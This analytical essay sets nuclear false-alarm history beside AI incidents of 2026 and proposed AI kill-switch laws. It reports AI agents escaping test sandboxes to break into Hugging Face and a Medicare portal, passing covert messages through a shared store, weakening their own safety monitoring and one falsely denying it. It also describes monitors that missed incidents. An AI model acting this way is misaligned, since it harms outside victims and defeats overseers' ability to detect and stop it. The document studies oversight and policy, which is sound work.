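The bunker crew and the command rockets are reasonably well documented, mainly through interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. The exact conditions for a launch are less certain, as is whether the crew were free to refuse. Some accounts describe a machine that could launch missiles without people, but Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered one and the leadership rejected it. Russia has not released the documents that could settle these questions.

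Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait for a warning to be confirmed, and missile submarines give American presidents a similar reason to wait. But Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who studied the system, was uneasy about so much automation and about leaving launch orders to so few people. A crew cut off underground would have had little chance to check whether the conditions were really met. One accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow might also have met two of the conditions at once, by registering on the sensors and cutting off the leaders.

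### Did a human in the loop save us?

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" had worked well in these incidents. Chatham House finds that reliance on humans as gatekeepers is a common theme in its case studies, which include the 1983 alarm. But if a simple rule had replaced the people, allowing a launch only when satellites and radar both showed an attack, it would also have prevented a launch in all four cases in the table. The cases therefore can't show how much human judgment contributed and how much having a second source did. In Hawaii, a person relying on a single source sent out a false warning.

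In June 1980, officers noticed that the numbers were changing at random and differed between command posts, which a simple rule would have missed. But this skill could also lead to a missed activation. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An enemy who knew what American officers would dismiss as a fault could deliberately send it before attacking.

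The cases can't establish a success rate for human judgment either. If officials had a 1% chance of launching in response to each false warning, they would get through four warnings without a launch 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If the chance were 20%, they would still do so 41% of the time. Four good outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the officials were reliable, even before considering how the cases came to be known.

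If a false warning had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Historians would therefore find only cases in which officials avoided war, whether those officials were reliable or just lucky. More cases of the same kind would not remove this survivorship bias.

The records are also incomplete. NORAD kept no log of false messages caused by equipment faults before June 1980, though its staff thought they happened two or three times a year. The same chip had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980, which did not become public until 2012. Brown advised Carter that the Pentagon should make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

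Smaller mistakes are better evidence because people survive to record them. The aircraft that took off after the all-clear, Strategic Air Command's second engine start and the Hawaii alert show that people can make a false alarm worse. In the first two cases, the people involved were following procedures.

### Confirmation before an irreversible act

The cases support requiring independent confirmation before an irreversible act. Under the earlier cost formula, acting first was better if an override could quickly limit the harm. Nobody can override a missile in flight, so confirmation has to come before launch.

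Adding a person is not enough to catch a false warning if that person looks at the same faulty display. SAC's officers could check the June warnings because they also received data that bypassed NORAD's faulty equipment. A second officer in Hawaii would have helped only if that officer had judged the recording independently.

A person is still worth having as an additional check, because a rule covers only the situations its writers imagined. If the person wrongly refuses to launch, leaders can reconsider when more data arrive, which they can't do after a wrong launch. But some missiles on the ground may be destroyed while they wait. American planners worried about this in the late 1970s and adopted an option to launch while under attack. Blair argued that this option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

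Reversible steps can make waiting less dangerous. Starting the bombers' engines gave them a better chance of escaping if the attack was real, and the crews could shut them down if it was not. But the other side may notice such steps and take precautions of its own. In 1980 reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and a defense official could not assure them that it wouldn't.

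Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. They admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question, but nobody they interviewed disagreed.

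## AI incidents of 2026 and how they were stopped

In most of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, the company running the model noticed nothing for days or months, and some incidents were over before anyone could have stopped them. Missile officers, by contrast, had sensors built to warn them within minutes.

### What is on record

The table covers incidents for which a company or government has given at least some of the dates. A dash marks missing information. All the incidents happened in training or testing, usually with some of the normal safeguards switched off.

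| Incident | Began | First noticed | What ended it | Rule or person | Government told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August, by Anthropic | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | April or later | 24 July, by Anthropic | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | April or later | Within an hour, by the site that hosted it | The site removed the software; the session later timed out | Rule | – |
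| Anthropic research model breaks into a company | April or later | 24 July, by Anthropic | The model stopped itself | Neither | – |
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | – | – | 10 September |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 9 July | 11–13 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off network access | Person | – |
| OpenAI model gets past network restrictions | 20 September | Within 15 minutes, by a monitor | Staff stopped the run by hand | Person, after a rule failed | – |

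### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

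Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared software store to exchange messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the store to communicate and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

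A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

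The decision of 27 June was close to paralysis, since the staff knew roughly what the agents were doing and could have stopped the run. But they were running a hacking test, so signs of hacking probably looked like a normal result. The restart on 7 July was a different mistake, because OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about without finding out what the agents had been using it for.

Hugging Face's own security team stopped the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first hostile action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, after the team cut off network access. The date of detection is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's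 *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives only "earlier this week". On either account, Hugging Face noticed the attack at least six days before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, because the agents were by then attacking OpenAI's internal systems. At 14:43 they stole login tokens, which they used to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

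OpenAI's August rule would have required staff to pause the run by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents stole the tokens. That deadline allows the full 30 minutes for staff to hear of the alert and another 30 to investigate it.

OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. Its technical report gives no date for notifying any government.

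### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct the breach of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

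OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email 35.5 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

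Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency about the breach on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing an outbreak as serious enough to report. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to notify the agency, although it didn't need to finish its investigation to tell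 the agency that its website had a security flaw.

A faster warning could have helped, because Services Australia's staff did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and other attackers might have found it in that time. The agent had apparently finished nearly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, so a faster shutdown would not have helped.

### Anthropic's four incidents

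OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything.

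In each test, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching the logs would have had time to step in.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside computers had already run it. The removal was the only automatic response in the table that clearly worked. Anthropic believes the computers all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's database. The run ended when the model's session timed out while it was preparing another package.

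An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. A working way to give up might have ended that run sooner than any monitor. OpenAI's tests had a similar fault. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

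Anthropic also tested whether a reminder would have stopped Mythos 5. Researchers inserted a message restating which systems were in bounds. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier, so telling a model to stop is a poor substitute for being able to cut it off.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. An official deciding in July whether to declare an emergency would have relied on the milder account.

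In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. This kind of interference can stop an automatic trigger from receiving its signal. Staff also can't clear an alarm by asking the agent what it did, because it may answer falsely.

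### Stops ordered on judgment

In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block new Anthropic models. This was a government decision rather than an automatic trigger, and it shows that officials can delay a new model without a law written for AI emergencies. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to stop a model that is misbehaving inside its developer's own test environment, as OpenAI's agents were doing that month. Bills in Congress and California would create more direct powers.

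OpenAI ordered several stops of its own:

- By 20 July it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited use inside the company had revealed kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed.
- On 25 July it stopped all use and training of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.
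- On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- On 20 September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after the failed automatic shutdown described at the start. The pause lasted until 1 October.

People chose when to begin these stops, but OpenAI set a condition for ending some of them. It wrote in August that many workloads would stay paused until they met a new security standard, which is a sounder basis for restarting than the one it used on 7 July.

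Anthropic decided differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The two companies had different evidence, since OpenAI's models had found new software flaws and worked together, while Anthropic's had each worked alone and used a connection that someone had left open. Still, Anthropic made this argument before it had finished reassessing Mythos 5, and neither company needed an outside body's agreement.

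By the earlier arithmetic, a company will rarely choose to stop if it pays for the stop but suffers little of the harm. OpenAI may have been more willing to stop because its agents had also broken into its own systems, so it bore more of the harm than a company usually does.

### What can happen in 35 seconds

OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its 35-second halt stops the output of a job, a piece of computing work such as a training run or a test. A person or a rule still has to trigger the halt.

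Once an order exists, carrying it out within 35 seconds is fast enough for incidents like those of July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the intruders over 107.8 hours, according to noze. That averages between one and two actions every 35 seconds. At that rate, agents would have taken about 900 actions in the five hours and 34 minutes between OpenAI's alert and its first stop.

Halting one job doesn't necessarily halt a model, because the model may be running in many jobs at once. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Halting a model also doesn't remove what it has already set up. An agent created an administrator account on 19 July, and responders didn't delete it until more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

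OpenAI's technical report also describes a tool, still in development in August, that would end a test if the staff on call didn't answer an alert within a short time. The London Metal Exchange had no equivalent rule for trading in 2022, when its managers slept through the rise in nickel prices.

### Where the time went

| Interval | Length | Multiple of 35 seconds | Time lost mainly in |
|---|---|---|---|
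| Anthropic's January incident to its discovery | At least 182 days | 449,000 | Noticing |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other incidents to its discovery | At least 85 days | 210,000 | Noticing |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | 133,000 | Noticing |
| OpenAI's record to its email to Australia | At least 29 days | 72,000 | Deciding to tell |
| OpenAI's models regain internet access to its alert, July | 11 days 12 hours | 28,000 | Noticing |
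| OpenAI's email to the prime minister's office hearing | 9 days | 22,000 | Passing on the news |
| OpenAI's alert to its first stop, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | 570 | Understanding and deciding |
| Acknowledged alert to manual stop, 20 September | About 2.5 hours | 260 | Executing |

Slow execution was the main problem only in September. If the 35-second system had existed then and someone had used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have stopped within about 19 minutes of the escape rather than after nearly three hours. OpenAI was right to fix the delay, but the system would have done little in the earlier incidents. In July, about 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's first stop passed before the alert, and most of the rest passed before anyone gave an order.

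The entry for July depends on which warning counts as the first. If it is the alert of 27 June, OpenAI noticed the problem 11 days before the agents returned to the internet and lost that time working out what it had found. More authority would not have helped OpenAI much, and the same was true of the operators at Three Mile Island.

Better monitors should shorten the longest delays. OpenAI says that its current system, which uses AI to read models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. Alerts also achieve little if staff respond as they did on 27 June, but the 30-minute rule should make that response less likely.

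Anthropic's tests found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

### The incidents nobody has disclosed

These figures cover only the incidents that companies found and published, or that victims noticed. Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's alert led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led to Anthropic's search. OpenAI's search then found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face's staff had missed the intrusion and the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the public might not know about most of the other incidents.

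Anthropic's first review found three incidents but left out a set of records from tests that also had internet access. The company found those records in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million records, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

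Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population from two independent searches. If one search finds n₁ animals, the other finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For Anthropic's two reviews, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which would mean that none remain hidden. But the reviews weren't independent. The people who designed the second already knew about all four incidents, and both reviews relied on AI to read the records, so the AI in the second could misread an incident in the same way as the AI in the first.

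Selective publication could also make companies look slower than they are. If a monitor catches an agent within a minute and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else, the company has little reason to publish anything. Undiscovered incidents would have the opposite effect, since their delays are still growing. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose. Axios notes that Meta has also reported a model breaking into real systems during testing, so the problem isn't confined to the two companies with the longest lists.

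## Emergency shutdown powers proposed in Congress and California

Congress has never passed a law for shutting down a dangerous AI model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Several members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed frameworks, but none had become law by early December.

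### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu wants the bill to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It would cover companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

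The revenue test exempts small firms, but it may also exempt the newest models, because the revenue has to come from "such technology". If that phrase means one particular model, the Act does not cover a research model that a company has never released, since that model has no revenue. The Act does cover it if the phrase means the company's large models in general. The distinction matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model.

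The Act would require the companies it covers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Act doesn't expressly require them to test these controls, and a technical defect is not a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of finding it. A company whose automatic shutdown failed when it was needed, as OpenAI's did in September, might therefore pay no penalty.

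### Four kinds of incident

Any of these is a "covered incident":

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one. The culprit could be the AI or a person.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
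- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Although the thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million in damage are numerical, no instrument could measure them directly, as an automatic trigger would require. If an AI system disrupted a hospital's records, doctors and lawyers might argue for months about which deaths it had caused. Estimating the damage would take just as long, and the company with the best data would have a reason to keep the estimates low.

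The other three kinds of incident require no harm. The Act also defines loss of control much more broadly than usual, because it includes cases where control is easy to regain. Its examples include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission or subverting a monitor. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring would probably qualify, and one agent's false denial also looks like concealment. OpenAI said such behaviour might be benign, but it could meet the same legal condition as an AI system killing ten people.

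Definitions this broad could make covered incidents common, and requiring one would then do little to limit the Secretary's power. The main limit would be the requirement that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

### What the Secretary may do

Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary "may" order the company to act. This power is conditional, and even a thousand deaths would not trigger an order automatically. The Secretary also decides whether the condition has been met, so the power is looser than that of a harbour master who must wait for a set wind speed.

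The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The Act sets no deadline for consulting them or for deciding. An order could require anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

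A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the Act doesn't take that power away.

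So a company that received a mistaken order might wait a week for an answer from the official who made the mistake. If the shutdown cost the company and its customers $15 million a day, the week would cost them $105 million, more than the damage threshold for an AI failure to count as a covered incident.

The Act also sets no end date for an order, unlike the rules for American market halts and WHO's emergency recommendations. A shutdown would last until the Secretary withdrew the order or a court struck it down. Adding an expiry date would be simple and would force the Secretary to look at the evidence again.

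A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, but only after notice and the chance of a hearing. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would ruin a company near the threshold of $500 million in revenue, because they would equal that entire amount. A company that took in $100 million a day from its models could pay the fine and keep most of the money. The Secretary's stronger option against a company of that size is to ask the attorney general to sue, because a judge can order the company to comply.

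The Act addresses overreaction more than paralysis. The Secretary must report to Congress after issuing an order, but not after deciding against one. A Secretary who let a dangerous model run because hospitals depended on it would leave no official record of the choice. The bank closure rule is better on this point because a regulator who doesn't close a critically undercapitalised bank must explain why in writing.

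### The Hugging Face break-in under the Act

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists the break-in as one of two recent incidents whose problems the bill addresses, which makes it a useful test case for the bill.

OpenAI is large enough to fall under the Act, leaving aside the question about research models. Nobody is known to have died, and no public estimate puts the damage near $100 million. There is also no sign that the models resisted a shutdown order in July. Whether the agents concealed anything is arguable. They passed messages through a shared software store and later read the credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, but neither act proves that they hid anything from a monitor.

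Loss of control fits best, because OpenAI did not intend its models to break into another company. Its lawyers could argue that OpenAI did intend the models to pass the test, and that only their methods were unintended. That argument is probably too narrow, because the Act's examples of loss of control include breaking safety restrictions and disobeying instructions, which are mostly about methods.

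It is harder to tell whether the exclusion for structured testing applies. OpenAI would argue roughly that it does, because the models were taking a test with set tasks and scores, the test was still running while they attacked Hugging Face, and everything they did was an attempt to complete it. The Act defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" but leaves "other structured testing" undefined. On OpenAI's argument, such testing needn't be controlled, because Congress could have required that and didn't.

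The government would reply that courts often read a general phrase that follows a specific one as covering only things of the same kind. "Other structured testing" would then also need a controlled environment, and this one stopped being controlled when the models reached the internet. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its servers were never included in the test. OpenAI's reading would also let a developer avoid the Act by calling almost any risky run a test.

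The sponsors' announcement helps the government less than one would expect. It names the break-in but says the bill covers future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", and these models were in a test. The posted text is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, about three hours after the last hostile action at Hugging Face and eight days before OpenAI told the public, so the drafters can't have written the exclusion with this case in mind.

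The government's reading seems to fit the definition of red-teaming and the purpose of the bill better, but it is uncertain enough to worry a Secretary who has to decide within hours. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges have interpreted such laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so a court could reject the Secretary's reading long after the shutdown, as happened with the Credit Suisse bonds.

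This phrase matters because all the incidents that companies dated and disclosed in 2026 happened in training or testing. If OpenAI's reading is right, the Act would not cover most of the incidents in testing. It would probably still cover the September escape, which happened in a training run. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment or interacts with anything that belongs to an outsider.

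Even on the government's reading, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its own alert with the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It would have had until 4 August to report, and it shut down the research model before that date. An order might still have helped a little, because government auditors checking compliance might have been quicker to find the version that OpenAI's staff at first overlooked.

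### Acting on a risk

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. The Act also says the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have graduated measures ready for when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. These measures include slowing a model down, restricting what it can do, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an older version. Companies would build and use the measures themselves, and the Act does not let the Secretary order their use because of a risk alone.

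Some supporters describe the bill as broader than it is. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The announcement also presents the bill as an answer to the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law in June. But officials were concerned then about the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, which is not a covered incident. Under the bill, the Secretary could not have stopped the models unless one of them had also done something on the list of covered incidents.

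The gap could be expensive. Suppose officials think a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage over the next week, and shutting it down for that week would cost $100 million. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the cost of the shutdown, but under the Act the Secretary would still have to wait for an incident.

Because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, officials might not have to wait long. A model that tampers with its monitor, for example, gives them grounds to act before anybody is hurt. This works for models that misbehave in small ways first, but not for one that behaves well until a criminal uses it to attack a power grid. Still, requiring an incident gives a court something to check, whereas officials can imagine a credible risk for almost any powerful model.

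### California's order and report

California already regulates the most advanced models under SB 53, which took effect in 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. It also notes that a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control.

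SB 53 also has a testing exclusion, but it is narrower. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count as an incident unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A similar clause in the AI Kill Switch Act would have made OpenAI's argument much harder to sustain, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether models would attack third parties.

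On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed *EXECUTIVE ORDER N-9-26*, which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. These were to include a kill switch for frontier models and a definition of reportable incidents broad enough to cover that summer's cases. The order itself created no shutdown power. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch two years earlier.

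The order asked about requiring an independent organisation to keep checking that the switch works, which the federal bill does not require. Regular outside tests are the obvious way to find a hidden fault, like the one in the Salem reactor's breakers, before an emergency.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours.

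If the state can order a shutdown only after a company refuses to act, the people who know the system best get the first chance to stop it, which should reduce needless orders. But officials lose time while they ask, and a company can stall without refusing. A bill could limit the delay by treating silence as a refusal after an hour or so. It would also have to name the official who decides, describe the evidence that official needs, and give companies a way to challenge an order in court.

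In the disclosed incidents of 2026, developers mostly failed to notice what their models were doing, and no developer is known to have refused a request to stop. In such cases, the 48-hour reporting rule may matter more than the shutdown power. If the rule had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 14 August, two days after recording it. It reported on 10 September.

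Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act's standard, this one would let officials act on a dangerous ability before anything had gone wrong, though with less evidence. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary in the trade publication Bureau of AI, rightly points out that both "serious and immediate danger" and California's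 "emergency" call for judgment rather than measurement.

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed within two weeks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate it above two competing bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. Most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months, including the placement of government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack the evaluators who could best judge when to do so.

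| Proposal | Condition for stopping a model | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
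| FRONTIER Act | The model is dangerous | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Revised bill released in the House |
| California's report | An emergency, if the company refuses to act | State officials | Recommendations only |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the other proposals because it would create a licensing system. If officials hesitate, a model stays unreleased, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it keeps running. That protects the public when officials fail to act, but burdens developers and their customers, who could wait months for a harmless model. Licensing also does less about models that misbehave during training or testing, before anyone has applied to release them.

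In September, negotiators on an older Senate draft wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, which could have ended California's plan (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws, so a company could receive separate orders from Washington and Sacramento about the same model. Having two authorities makes a missed activation less likely but a false one more likely, as in a reactor that shuts down on a signal from either of two sensors.

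The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any federal bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Should officials have this power?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who would use it and fairly clear about what it would do, listing actions from suspending an account to a full shutdown. The Act does a poor job of setting out when those actions would be justified, because its definition of loss of control includes trivial cases and its testing exclusion may leave out serious ones. A bill for California's plan still has to address all three questions.

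A government could also misuse such a power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic measures to control AI tend to concentrate power, and that it is better to make society resilient to AI's failures. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a time when its model had pursued an unintended goal. An order would take effect at once, and the first appeal would go back to the same Secretary. Companies' confidential submissions would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders would struggle to check the evidence.

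The sponsors reply that the government has already shut down models using a law meant for exports, and that a clear process is better than improvising. The Act does include protections designed for shutdowns, such as the proportionality requirement and the report to Congress. But it doesn't amend export law, so a future Commerce Secretary who found the new process inconvenient could still use that law to shut down models, as the department did in June.

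Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result shows support for requiring companies to have a switch, the less controversial half of the bill, but doesn't show how many voters want a cabinet secretary to control it. In the same announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that brakes let cars go fast and that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers. If he is right, companies have a reason to build switches even without a law. The better argument for a legal duty is that a developer bears all the cost of a stop but would suffer only part of the harm it prevents.

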